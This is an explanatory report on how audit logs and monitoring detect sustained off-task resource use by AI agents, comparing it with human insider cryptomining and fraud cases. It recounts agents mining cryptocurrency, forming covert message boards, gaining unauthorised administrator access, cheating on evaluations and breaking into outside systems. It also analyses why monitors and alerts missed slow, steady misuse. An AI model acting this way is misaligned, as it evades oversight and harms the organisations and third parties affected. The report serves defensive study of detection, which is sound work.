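# Audit logs and monitoring for detecting sustained off-task resource use by AI agents

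## What off-task resource use is and what delays its detection

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Each action that reaches outside the model is a tool call, which is a request to run a shell command, search the web, start a job on a graphics processor (GPU) or query some other program. A session is an agent's continuous run on one assigned task. Many sessions last minutes, but sessions with the newest systems can last days or weeks.

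Agents leave two kinds of record. An agent trace records, in order, a session's instructions, tool calls, results and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning. An audit log is a time-stamped record of who or what did which action, which an organisation keeps for later checking. It usually covers many agents and people, and much of it comes from systems that predate agents, such as firewalls and the schedulers that allocate GPUs. If an agent starts a background program on a GPU and the agent's session then ends, the trace ends too, but the scheduler's log continues to show the GPU in use.

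Off-task resource use is an agent's use of computing power, tools, network or money for work outside its assigned task. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of the coding agent ROME, reports that the agent diverted GPUs to mining cryptocurrency during training. Such use is off-task whatever the agent's motive, and the cause may be a quirk of training, a stranger's message or a badly written instruction. A record of the action alone is often not enough to determine whether the work belongs to the task.

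*Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "task alignment" from "action alignment". Task alignment means that someone with the authority to do so approved the objective the agent is pursuing, while action alignment means that a particular action serves that objective. For example, an agent with a weekly grocery budget might order an expensive blender. The invoice would be the same whether the agent was still shopping for groceries and had taken one misaligned action, or had switched to general shopping, a new objective that nobody approved.

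One member of the team also constructed, for each of the 45 planted instructions in two security benchmarks, a routine situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same thing. This was one person's exercise, and it shows that an innocent explanation is possible, not how often it is right. It is still a good reason to record the assigned task alongside the action, since a training run on a GPU looks much like any other, whether or not it was assigned.

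### Waste, exploration and theft

Off-task use is most easily confused with waste on the assigned task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 1,017 reports (15.4%) of agents that kept running without meaningful progress and 603 (9.1%) of agents that consumed more than the user expected. One user watched an agent make a separate model call for each of 50 items when a simple lookup would have done. These percentages are shares of reported failures, not of all sessions, but they suggest that an unexplained rise in use will often turn out to be a loop or an inefficient method. In those cases the agent is still working on its assigned task, and the remedy is to fix its method.

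Waste is harder to tell from off-task use when the wasted work has no end. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes researchers trying to draw agents into loops that consume resources. One agent responded to a monitoring request by starting two background scripts with no stopping condition, then declared the setup complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, it listed wasted resources and the difficulty of killing the processes later, but it left both scripts running. This is waste under the definition above, because the scripts do what the agent understood the assignment to be. But a month later, when nobody remembers the request, it will be hard to tell from the GPU bill whether the scripts were wasteful or off-task.

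Legitimate exploration is harder to separate from off-task use, because good work contains a lot of it. An agent that has to fix a failing test may read neighbouring code, try several libraries and run a small experiment that leads nowhere. All of that is on task, though none of it appears in the assignment. Siu and colleagues give the example of a support agent that investigates why one user cannot log in. Looking up flags on the account is a legitimate widening of the task, while changing the password rules for other users is a different task. An agent can cross that line gradually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model in internal use that noticed a missing resource, explored other machines under its owner's name and then tried, without success, to get into other employees' machines, all without a good reason. The first few minutes of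 this would probably have looked like diligent work. OpenAI judged the episode to be of low severity.

Theft of computing power differs from off-task use by an owner's own agents because outsiders run the work. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports on attackers who built an agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The access records should show a caller the owner doesn't know, and the owner can respond by blocking that caller.

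*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixed case, resource hijacking, in which an outsider gets the organisation's agent to do work for them without obtaining direct access to its resources. For example, the agent might train the outsider's personal model on a GPU that a project maintainer uses for testing official code. Each operation looks legitimate; the problem is where the task came from, who owns the resource and what purpose it serves. Across 300 simulated scenarios, such attempts succeeded at average rates between 70.0% and 89.6%, depending on the underlying model. On one agent framework, checking the requester's verified identity against a fixed list of permitted uses before the agent started cut the rate from 84.1% to 23.6%. Because the scenarios were designed as attacks, these figures measure how readily agents comply, not how often anyone tries.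 In the logs, hijacking looks like other off-task use, since the organisation's agent is working outside its task under its own credentials. The trace may be the only evidence that an outsider requested the work.

### Why sustained use is a different problem

Sustained off-task resource use has no single event that causes the damage, unlike an agent deleting a database, where the record of the deletion holds most of the evidence. The following example, which is invented and uses illustrative numbers, shows the difference.

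An organisation runs 400 agents on a shared pool of 1,000 GPUs. Each agent normally uses 40 GPU-hours a day (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour), spread over 25 sessions. The standard deviation is 24 GPU-hours, so a day at 16 or 64 is ordinary. One agent then starts running 2 GPUs around the clock on off-task work, which adds 48 GPU-hours a day and raises its average from 40 to 88.

Someone who watches only the pool's total use will not notice the extra work. The 400 agents together use 16,000 of the 24,000 GPU-hours available each day, so the extra work adds 0.3%. If the agents' daily use varies independently, the total differs from its average by about 480 GPU-hours (24 × √400) on a typical day, ten times what the extra work uses. A third of the pool is idle on average, so the extra job rarely keeps anyone else waiting, and nobody complains. Finding it by reading the sessions is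 no easier, because there are 10,000 a day.

The change is large relative to the agent's usual use, but a single hour or day of data is ambiguous. Two busy GPUs at three in the morning could belong to any heavy task, and 88 GPU-hours is only two standard deviations above the agent's normal day. With 400 agents, a few will reach that level on any given day for good reasons. Over ten days, the surplus grows to 480 GPU-hours, while the standard deviation of the agent's ten-day total is only about 76 (24 × √10) if each day's use is independent of the others. Real workloads do not meet that condition, because a demanding project can keep an agent busy for weeks, so evidence accumulates more slowly than this calculation suggests. Meanwhile, the off-task work uses another 48 GPU-hours each day.

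OpenAI met the same limit with the model described above, which it had trained for very long tasks. Its usual safeguards judged one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. Over hours, days or weeks, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to a result that nobody would have approved. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) gives a commercial example. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending business for three weeks, and customers gradually persuaded it to cut prices and give away stock until the business went broke. The paper attributes the divergence to the accumulated results, not to any one exchange. That seems slightly too strong, since the purchases included a live fish, which anyone reading the orders might have noticed, though off-task computing seldom includes anything so conspicuous.

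Adding up usage over time helps only if the totals cover the right unit. A lone agent using two GPUs off-task is hidden in the pool's total, so each agent needs its own record, but those records can miss a group acting together. Suppose that 48 agents each gave one GPU-hour a day to the same outside project. Each agent's daily use would rise from 40 to 41 GPU-hours, which would be hard to spot quickly in its own figures. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system for research computing clusters that checks whether agents with legitimate access still behave as their authorised tasks require. In the paper's experiments, a coordinated attack became visible only when AEGIS correlated behaviour across agents.

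### From onset to stop

The time to stop is the time from when off-task use begins until it ends. The detection delay is the part of that time before someone recognises the use as off-task. Detection requires several steps, and each can be delayed for different reasons.

1. Onset. The off-task work begins. It may begin as a ten-minute trial or grow out of legitimate exploration, and then nobody can date it exactly even afterwards. If a monitor learns what is normal while the work is already running, it will take the extra 48 GPU-hours as part of the agent's baseline, the level and variation of use that it treats as normal. It may then never raise an alert.

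2. Event recorded. Some instrument writes the use down. Where no instrument covers the resource, the delay has no limit. It is also long where an accounting system enters a job's use only when the job finishes, because a job that runs around the clock for a month doesn't finish.

3. Record available. A person or a program can now query the record. Nightly transfers cost a day and monthly invoices cost weeks. A log that another team keeps may wait until somebody thinks of asking for it.

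4. Alert raised. A rule or a statistical test fires. Many limits exist to catch spikes: a ceiling of 200 GPU-hours a day per agent would hardly ever fire on an agent that averages 88. A test tuned to small, lasting changes would fire, but it needs some days of data if it is not to fire constantly on innocent agents.

5. Alert read. Nights and weekends add to this, and so does a long queue. Staff who have closed a hundred false alarms will hurry less over the next one. Habit works in the same direction on the users' side: as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* observes, people who expect an agent to go on behaving as it did before stop checking some things and let it run longer unattended.

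6. Meaning recognised. The reader has to link the surplus to one agent, one session and one task, a step known as attribution, and then rule out a loop, a fruitful detour and a heavy week. Without the assigned task at hand this can take longer than everything before it.

7. Agent stopped. Somebody with the authority to stop the agent must decide to do so, at the risk of killing legitimate work, and must then end everything that it started. Background processes like those in *Agents of Chaos* can outlive the session that launched them.

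With invented durations, the records in the example might take one day to become available and the alert another five. People might then take two days to read the alert, three to work out what it means and one to stop the agent, for a total of 12 days and 576 GPU-hours. A much better alarm that took one day instead of five would still leave eight days, six of them due to the human steps.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives the best-dated real example of delayed detection. The agents were trying to solve cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI had set them, so this was not strictly off-task use, but nobody had authorised their methods. Around May 26, an internal team observed an agent using an improvised message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an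 alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation and to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run need not stop. A second alert on July 5 led responders to a compromised server, which they took offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognise the significance of the agents' communication. The evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI detected suspicious activity again on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face on July 20.

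Twenty-three days passed between the first alert and that recognition. Recording and alerting took very little of the time before July 5, and someone did read the June alert. The failure came at the sixth stage, where people had the facts but did not draw the conclusion, or one team had drawn part of it and another had not heard. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the company as having missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI put it more mildly, conceding that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Those signals were less clear at the time, because the activity that looked like hacking on June 27 came from an evaluation of hacking skills.

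These stages can happen in a different order. After the failures of its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it before anyone understands what is happening. The user then reviews what the agent has done and decides whether to let it continue. The agent can therefore be stopped without waiting for the slow human steps, but false alarms interrupt work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

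## How long human insiders went undetected, and what exposed them

Employees who use their employer's computers for private work are the closest human parallel to AI agents that work off-task. They have legitimate access and can use it this way for months. Courts and auditors have examined some of these cases and recorded the dates and sums involved. The four cases below all involve cryptocurrency mining, in which a computer earns coins by running calculations that verify transactions. Mining uses a lot of electricity and computing power, so anyone who pays for neither has a reason to keep it running.

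### Four cases of mining on an employer's account

An Bang had worked for 15 months as an operations engineer at the Chinese search company Baidu when he began mining cryptocurrency on its search servers. CnTechPost (2020), following the published court ruling, dates his first upload to the night of January 26, 2018 and his last deployment to May 30. Baidu then noticed that a large number of servers were running abnormally. When staff retrieved the operation logs, they found An's name, several earlier deployments and 155 servers under his control. He had used his own work account, so the logs probably held enough to identify him from the first night, 124 days before the last deployment, but staff checked them only because of the load on the servers. It is unclear why the load stood out only then, though the last deployment may have made it too high to ignore.

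Police confronted An on July 18, seven weeks after that deployment. In the meantime, Baidu had paid an outside firm 27,000 yuan to extract and analyse logs and write a report. An had made about 100,000 yuan ($14,300), and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. TechNode (2020) instead reports that 200 servers were mining between April and July. CnTechPost's version deserves more weight because it follows the ruling closely. It may also explain TechNode's count, since it says more than 200 servers received the instruction to download An's script.

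Nicholas Berthaume, a communications analyst at the US Federal Reserve Board, mined bitcoin on a Board server for more than two years, according to court documents cited in CoinDesk's *Federal Reserve Staffer Fined for Mining Bitcoins at Work*. SiliconANGLE's *Former Federal Reserve employee fined for mining bitcoin at work* (2017) places the mining between March 2012 and June 2014. *Statement of Mark Bialek, Inspector General for the Board of Governors* (2017) reports that Berthaume had changed security safeguards so that he could reach the server from home. He denied everything when investigators confronted him and later deleted the software remotely, so he evidently still had access after he came under suspicion. Forensic analysis confirmed his involvement, and he received 12 months' probation and a $5,000 fine.

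Bialek did not disclose what first drew attention to the server or estimate the cost, and his office could not establish how many bitcoins Berthaume had earned. His mining on a single server lasted 27 months, while the mining on 155 Baidu servers lasted about four. That difference is what one would expect if load exposes miners, though two cases cannot establish that it does.

Joshua Armbrust resigned from Digital River, an e-commerce and payments business, in February 2020. According to *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, 2025), he mined Ethereum between December 2020 and May 2021 through the company's account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. This cost the company more than $45,000 and earned him a little over $7,000. BeInCrypto adds that the mining ran every day from 6 PM to 7 AM, but also says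 it lasted over a year, which conflicts with the prosecutors' dates.

Prosecutors did not say what exposed Armbrust, but Amazon meters computing to charge for it, so a record of the mining must have existed from the first night. The mining added an average of at least $7,500 a month to the bill, and whether someone reading the bill would have noticed depends on how large it was. Armbrust had resigned ten months before the mining began, and ending his access at that point would have prevented all of it.

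In the last case, a director at the Korea Food Research Institute built a cryptocurrency mining server from 12 of the institute's GPUs and used the institute's budget for air conditioning. Cryptonews' *S Korean Government Agency Director ‘Ran Crypto Mining Server at Work’*, citing the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, reports that the server ran from April 2022 to September 2023 in a storage area that staff could not enter because of the pandemic. The institute became suspicious when an inventory check found GPUs missing, and a further check seemed to reveal an unauthorised connection to an outside network.

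The Asia Business Daily's *'Precious' GPU, Poorly Managed at Research Institutes* reports a loss of about 78 million won, including electricity and depreciation. Cryptonews gives 7.86 million won, so one of them probably misplaced a decimal point. The Asia Business Daily overstates its case when it argues that proper purchasing records and ledgers would have prevented the affair, since the auditors said that the director had forged documents and bought another GPU through a colleague's account. A ledger would have helped with the 12 GPUs, but an auditor who trusted the purchasing records would have attributed the other one to the colleague.

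Only the Baidu and Korean cases have a known trigger, and in neither was it routine log review. At Baidu, the logs were used to identify who was responsible only after the servers had started behaving abnormally. In Korea, the useful record was an equipment list, which an organisation would not normally consider a monitoring tool.

### How long fraud lasts

Four cases that reached the press are not enough to tell how long computer misuse by insiders usually lasts. Larger collections of cases exist for fraud, which partly overlaps with computer misuse.

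*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, while 5% ran for more than five years. The median loss rose from $40,000 for frauds caught in the first six months to $100,000 for those caught in the next six.

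ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. Private mining fits this definition, but most of the cases involve false invoices, padded expenses, bribes and the like. The nearest category, noncash assets, also has a median of 12 months before detection, and it includes stolen goods as well as misused equipment. People who steal money usually have to explain a gap in the accounts, and only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. But an employee who uses an idle server may have nothing to falsify, because nobody was going to compare the server's use with its intended work.

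The durations vary a good deal with how the fraud came to light:

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Tip | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 12 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Notification by police | 24 months |

ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. The data are consistent with that, but some of the gap probably comes from differences in which frauds each method catches. If monitoring caught only conspicuous frauds, and caught them early, the inconspicuous ones would continue until a tip or police notification exposed them. The data would then look similar even if monitoring did not speed up detection. Monitoring also accounts for few of the discoveries. In ACFE's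 breakdown of losses by detection method, 341 cases came from tips, 50 from automated monitoring and 34 from surveillance.

Frauds by higher-ranking people also lasted longer. The median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers and 23 months for owners or executives. People with more authority can presumably approve their own transactions and discourage questions, though they may also choose schemes that are harder to see.

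*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), an older study, gives a much longer figure. It examined fraud by insiders in the US financial sector for Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, which studies computer security, using 80 cases from 2005 to 2012 (Help Net Security, *Insider threat in financial services sector*). The insiders took a "low and slow" approach and typically went undetected for nearly 32 months (Dark Reading, *Insider Financial Fraud Largely Unsophisticated, But Costly*, 2012). On average, they had been in their jobs for more than five years before they started the fraud, according to the university's announcement (Software Engineering Institute, *Study Probes Insider Threat in Financial Services Sector*, 2012).

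CERT's figure of 32 months and ACFE's of 12 are closer than they look. The CERT figure appears to be an average, which a few decade-long frauds will raise, while ACFE's is a median, which they would hardly change. The CERT study also covered a single industry and was a collaboration with the US Secret Service, which is unlikely to hear about small and short-lived frauds. Both figures exclude undetected frauds.

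### Looking for insiders in the logs

User-behaviour analytics is software that searches logs for insiders without needing a complaint to prompt the search. It first links each event to a person's account and condenses the events into daily measures, such as the hour of the first login, the number of machines used and the volume of data sent out. It then learns a baseline for each measure from the person's history, and often a second one from colleagues in similar jobs. Finally, it scores each new day by how far it departs from those baselines.

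In the simplest version, the score is (x − μ) / σ, where x is today's value, μ is the person's average and σ is the standard deviation. An employee who logs in to an average of 5 machines a day, with a standard deviation of 2, would score 5 after logging in to 15 today. If everyone else in the department also logged in to 15 machines today, there was probably a software update, and comparing the employee with colleagues should lower the score. More elaborate systems train a neural network to predict a person's next day of activity from previous days, and treat a badly predicted day as suspicious. Both methods produce a ranked list, which investigators work through from the top.

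The four mining cases would have tested such a system in different ways. An's job was to run software on Baidu's search servers, so his deployments might have looked like ordinary work for him and his colleagues. The servers behaved oddly, but a system that scores people would not necessarily measure that. Berthaume should have been easier to detect, because few communications analysts run a server that connects to the Bitcoin network. But if the software had started learning in 2013, his baseline would already have included the mining. Any activity traceable to Armbrust after February 2020 was suspicious, and checking it against a list of current employees would have shown that without any statistics. The Korean server was in a storeroom, and logs of staff accounts might have contained little about it beyond its network connection.

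Researchers have few real logs to test on because companies rarely publish records of what their staff do. Many instead use synthetic data generated by CERT, which simulate an organisation's logins, file operations, email, web visits and use of removable drives, with a few invented insiders among the staff. Version 6.2 has 4,000 employees and five insiders, and about 470 of its roughly 135 million events record the insiders' misconduct.

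Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, trained neural networks on this version without labels identifying the insiders. Their best model gave the insiders' events anomaly scores at the 95.53rd percentile on average. The networks also did better than the older statistical methods tested in the paper. Scores this high let an investigator set aside most employees, but the top 4.47% of 4,000 is still about 179 people. An investigator who had to read down to that level would review roughly that many people every working day, nearly all of them innocent.

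Other ways of reporting results can make a detector look much better than it is. With 470 bad events among 135 million, a detector that never raised an alert would be right about more than 99.999% of events, so accuracy is close to useless as a measure. If a researcher splits the days at random into training and test sets, the same insider can appear in both, and the detector may recognise that insider's habits from training, which it could not do with an insider it had never seen.

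Even a carefully measured score may not hold on real logs. The simulated staff follow a model of office life, while real people change teams, share accounts, return from leave and work through the night before a deadline. Real logs also have gaps, and the insiders in them are not labelled. A result from version 6.2 rests on only five insiders, however many events they generate. A more basic problem for off-task computing is that none of the five steals computing power. They take data or, in one case, sabotage the employer, and the logs don't measure processor or GPU use. A good score on this dataset is therefore very weak evidence that a method would have found An.

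### What carries over to agents

Valid access is the feature of these cases that applies best to agents. An used his own work account and abused permissions that his job required. An AI agent working off-task also has valid access, so checking its credentials will only confirm that it may use the machine. The misuse can also be gradual or steady, as it was in these cases. An added deployments over four months, and Berthaume's server did the same thing every day for more than two years, so after a while there was no change to notice.

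Unread logs may be a bigger problem with agents than with people, because agents produce far more text than employees do and people will probably read a smaller fraction of it. An agent's trace can cover nearly everything it does. No employer has a comparable record of An's four months, and Berthaume could deny what he had done until forensic analysis exposed it. But the Baidu logs were good enough to identify An, and a fuller record would not have helped while nobody was looking at it.

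Several of the signals that expose people are weak or absent in agents. Mining from 6 PM to 7 AM is suspicious in an office worker, but an agent may have legitimate work at any hour. Investigators could trace Armbrust's coins to his exchange account and then to his bank, whereas an agent's off-task work may produce nothing that anyone sells. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign, and it lists refusal to take holidays among the costliest, but these signs have no obvious equivalent in software.

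The loss of tips is the most serious of these. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's collection, and 55% of them came from employees, who had seen or heard something that no control had picked up. An agent has no colleagues sitting nearby, and the people who share its GPUs will seldom notice a small extra job. An organisation that replaces staff with agents therefore loses the channel that found the most fraud, and has to make up for it with monitoring, which found much less in ACFE's data.

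Agents could start in minutes what An deployed over months, and many copies could do so at once, which would leave less time to respond but produce a much more visible jump in load. Copies are also easier to compare than engineers in the same department, who do different work, because an operator can run two copies on the same task and see whether their resource use differs. But an agent's own history is a less reliable guide than an employee's, because a new model or a new kind of assignment can change its normal use overnight.

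For these reasons, the median times to detect fraud should not be used to predict how long agents will go undetected. The twelve-month median reflects how long people took to notice fraud by other people, largely by talking to each other.

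## How off-task use by AI agents has been found so far

Organisations have published dated accounts of only a few incidents in which their agents used computers in ways that nobody had approved. These organisations all detected the use and disclosed it, so their accounts can't show how often such use goes undetected. The accounts do record which signal reached people first and how long people took to understand it.

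The cases fit the definition of off-task resource use to different degrees. ROME's cryptocurrency mining fits it fully. OpenAI's agents mostly pursued their assigned tasks by forbidden means, though some eventually abandoned those tasks. The agent that broke into an Australian government portal was doing the research its task called for. But in each case someone had to work out from records that an agent was behind the activity, and the delays arose in the same places.

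### ROME: alerts that looked like a break-in

The developers of ROME, who are affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, learned of the cryptocurrency mining from a firewall. *Let It Flow* reports that the firewall flagged traffic from the training servers for breaking security rules, and that some of that traffic resembled mining. The team at first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder, which was reasonable because intruders often hijack servers to mine.

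The violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers then compared the firewall alert times with records of training and the agent's tool calls. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs of those episodes showed that the agent had started the activity itself.

An invented example shows why this comparison works. Suppose that one kind of episode occupies a server for a tenth of the time. A single alert during such an episode could easily be a coincidence, but the chance that five alerts at unrelated times would all fall within such episodes is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. On a server that runs many episodes at once, every alert will coincide with some episode, so the method fails unless another record ties the traffic to one of them. ROME's developers had built a system that gives each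 task its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and collects logs centrally. That presumably made the comparison much easier than it would be in an organisation where separate teams keep the firewall logs and the agent traces.

The first signal came from the network, not the GPUs. The software that trains ROME can move GPUs between running agents and updating the model, and the demand for each rises and falls within every training cycle. Some GPUs also sit partly idle while the slowest agents finish. A modest mining job could be hard to see in GPU figures that vary this much.

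The firewall could catch the mining because mining software has to communicate with outside computers. If the agent had used the same GPU time for work that needed no outside connection, such as training its own small model, the firewall would have had no traffic to flag. The ROME case shows that network monitoring can expose one kind of off-task computing, but it is weak evidence about other kinds.

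*Let It Flow* does not report how long the mining lasted or how much GPU time it used, so nobody outside the team can calculate how long it took to detect. The mining recurred across runs, which suggests that it continued for some time after the firewall's first alert, while the team was still looking for an intruder.

### OpenAI: ten weeks of signals

OpenAI's agents left a much fuller record, and OpenAI's technical report dates many of the events to the minute. The company meant most of the agents to work in isolation, and many to work without internet access, but it let them install software from a shared package server. On May 12, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on that server asking other agents to upload it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became the message board described earlier. The May 12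 note is the better choice for the onset because it is the first known attempt to reach other agents, although an agent had written a file to the server as early as April 20, which could support an earlier date.

A team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board around May 26, 14 days after that note. It also saw instances of forbidden internet access. Whether or not the team told anyone, the leaders of the security response apparently still didn't know in July.

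The next signal was an alert on June 27 from a security tool that detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The responders had correctly identified most of the problem on their first attempt, but the on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

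Agents had gained administrator control of the package server on June 26, the day before the alert, but responders did not discover this until July 5. An alarm with a known, approved source usually counts as explained, but the approval in this case covered the test and not everything the agents did while taking it.

An outage led them to it. The agents' traffic had grown so heavy that the package server became unavailable late on July 4. This was the only signal in the history that came from the amount of resources the agents were using. It resembles the Baidu case, where staff looked at the logs only once the servers were running abnormally. The outage was a crude detector because it came 53 days after the first note, and a group of agents that generated less traffic might never have caused one.

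Responders acted quickly on July 5 and treated the problem as a compromised server. They took the server offline, withdrew the login that many agents had shared, and blocked the known route to administrator control. They brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), clearing the message board was a side effect of this work. The company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and by the afternoon of July 8 agents had set up a new board in a form the repairs did not cover.

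Responders fixed the problem they had diagnosed but had not considered the agents' role in it. OpenAI had trained the model behind the new board during the weeks when the first board was open, so clearing the server did not remove anything the model had learned from using it. If responders had concluded that agents were cooperating without permission, they would have had a reason to examine the model and its training before restarting the evaluations.

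### How the connection was finally made

Between July 11 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for clues about how ExploitGym would score them. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed a security incident on July 16, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On July 17, four days after the attack ended, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer and possible victim to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's own data.

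At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on internal accounts. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. This was fast compared with responses in the previous two months, but in the meantime agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster.

OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face on July 20, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with another company. The alert itself had not pointed to Hugging Face. The responders contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package server. As with ROME, the explanation came from comparing two sets of records, here held by two different companies.

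iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed the break-in only well after its containment, by which time the FBI had been alerted. The sources are unnamed, but OpenAI's own dates support them on the delay, with a week between Hugging Face cutting off the agents and OpenAI recognising them as its own.

Wider containment began on July 20, which was 69 days after the first note, 55 after the staff sighting, 23 after the June alert and 15 after the July 5 response. Nobody at OpenAI had seen the board during the first 14 days. For the other 55, about four-fifths of the total, at least one person at the company had evidence that agents were communicating in a way nobody had intended. Better sensors could have shortened the first 14 days, but most of the delay was in recognizing the problem and escalating it.

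The delay can also be counted from July 8, since the July 5 response removed the first board. That gives 12 days instead of 69, but it makes the monitoring look worse. OpenAI's list of key events shows no alert between the creation of the second board and July 19, although hundreds of agents were using the board and breaking into another company. OpenAI says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both counts are fair. The 69 days are how long OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing, and the 12 days are how long one channel stayed open.

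Stopping the agents also took longer than the date of July 20 suggests. OpenAI reported that all work involving the model family was shut down by July 23, and it ended training and inference (running the trained model) for the main model on July 25. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. The low traffic may explain why this version was found last, and an agent using two GPUs in a pool of a thousand would probably also be found late.

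### How many agents took part

The activity had become large before anyone recognised it. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices over six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both non-profits that study risks from advanced AI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

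More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message and sent over a thousand messages between them. By July 11 most of the agents active on it were taking part in the attack. An organisation that reviews its logs once a week could have missed the entire progression from one request for help to a joint operation by hundreds of agents.

Part of this was off-task use in the strict sense. OpenAI had given each agent its own evaluation task, but some agents stopped working on theirs and gathered access or information for the group. Others risked their own success by running experiments to learn something the group could use. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Anyone comparing that trace with the assigned task could have seen, without statistics, that the agent had left its task. But comparing them was difficult because OpenAI had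 launched tens of thousands of agents, and many of the traces ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

Much of the effort was also wasted. Most of the agents had already found the correct answer to their task by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found it, and some therefore kept working for days. This work could not improve their scores because OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Waste and off-task use can thus occur in the same session, and a monitor that gives each session only one of these labels will sometimes miss the other.

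Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues say how much computing power was involved, and OpenAI removed some quantitative details from the independent report to protect its intellectual property. The number of files on the package server gives some idea of the scale. The part of its storage that held the main board contained about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had posted. An initial inspection of the rest suggested that less than 5% came from ordinary use of the server and that most came from attempts to cheat on cybersecurity tasks.

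Those proportions are rough because they come from a sample that an AI model selected. Even so, if nearly everything in a store of software packages is unrelated to installing software, a simple comparison of the server's contents with what the agents' tasks required could have given reason to investigate. A monitor that looked only for changes might have done worse, because the server was rebuilt on July 6 and the board appeared on July 8, leaving about two days to learn a baseline free of the agents' messages.

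The count of 1,200 is probably lower than the number of agents that used any such board between May and July. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the boards that agents used during training in May and June. Wijk and colleagues also estimate that their data captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The later compromise of OpenAI's systems and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation were also out of scope, and the investigation did not independently check OpenAI's account of who saw which alert.

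Recognising off-task use can take a lot of work, even for people who know what they are looking for. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, and agents had altered parts of some of them. They could not read that much themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents and used about $400,000 worth of model access. The analysing agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. On-call staff deciding on a weekend whether to stop an evaluation will have less time and less help.

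### The Medicare portal: a search of old records

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal, at around 4 to 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia (June 18 in UTC).

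No alert seems to have reached anyone at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. OpenAI found the access only after the Hugging Face incident, when it searched its stored records of past training and evaluation runs.

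Sources differ slightly on when OpenAI found the activity. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post, relays OpenAI's statement that it found the activity in mid-August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) says only August. The firmest date comes from the tabled documents, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. Somebody may have found the activity earlier, so on this evidence OpenAI took at most 54 days to find it.

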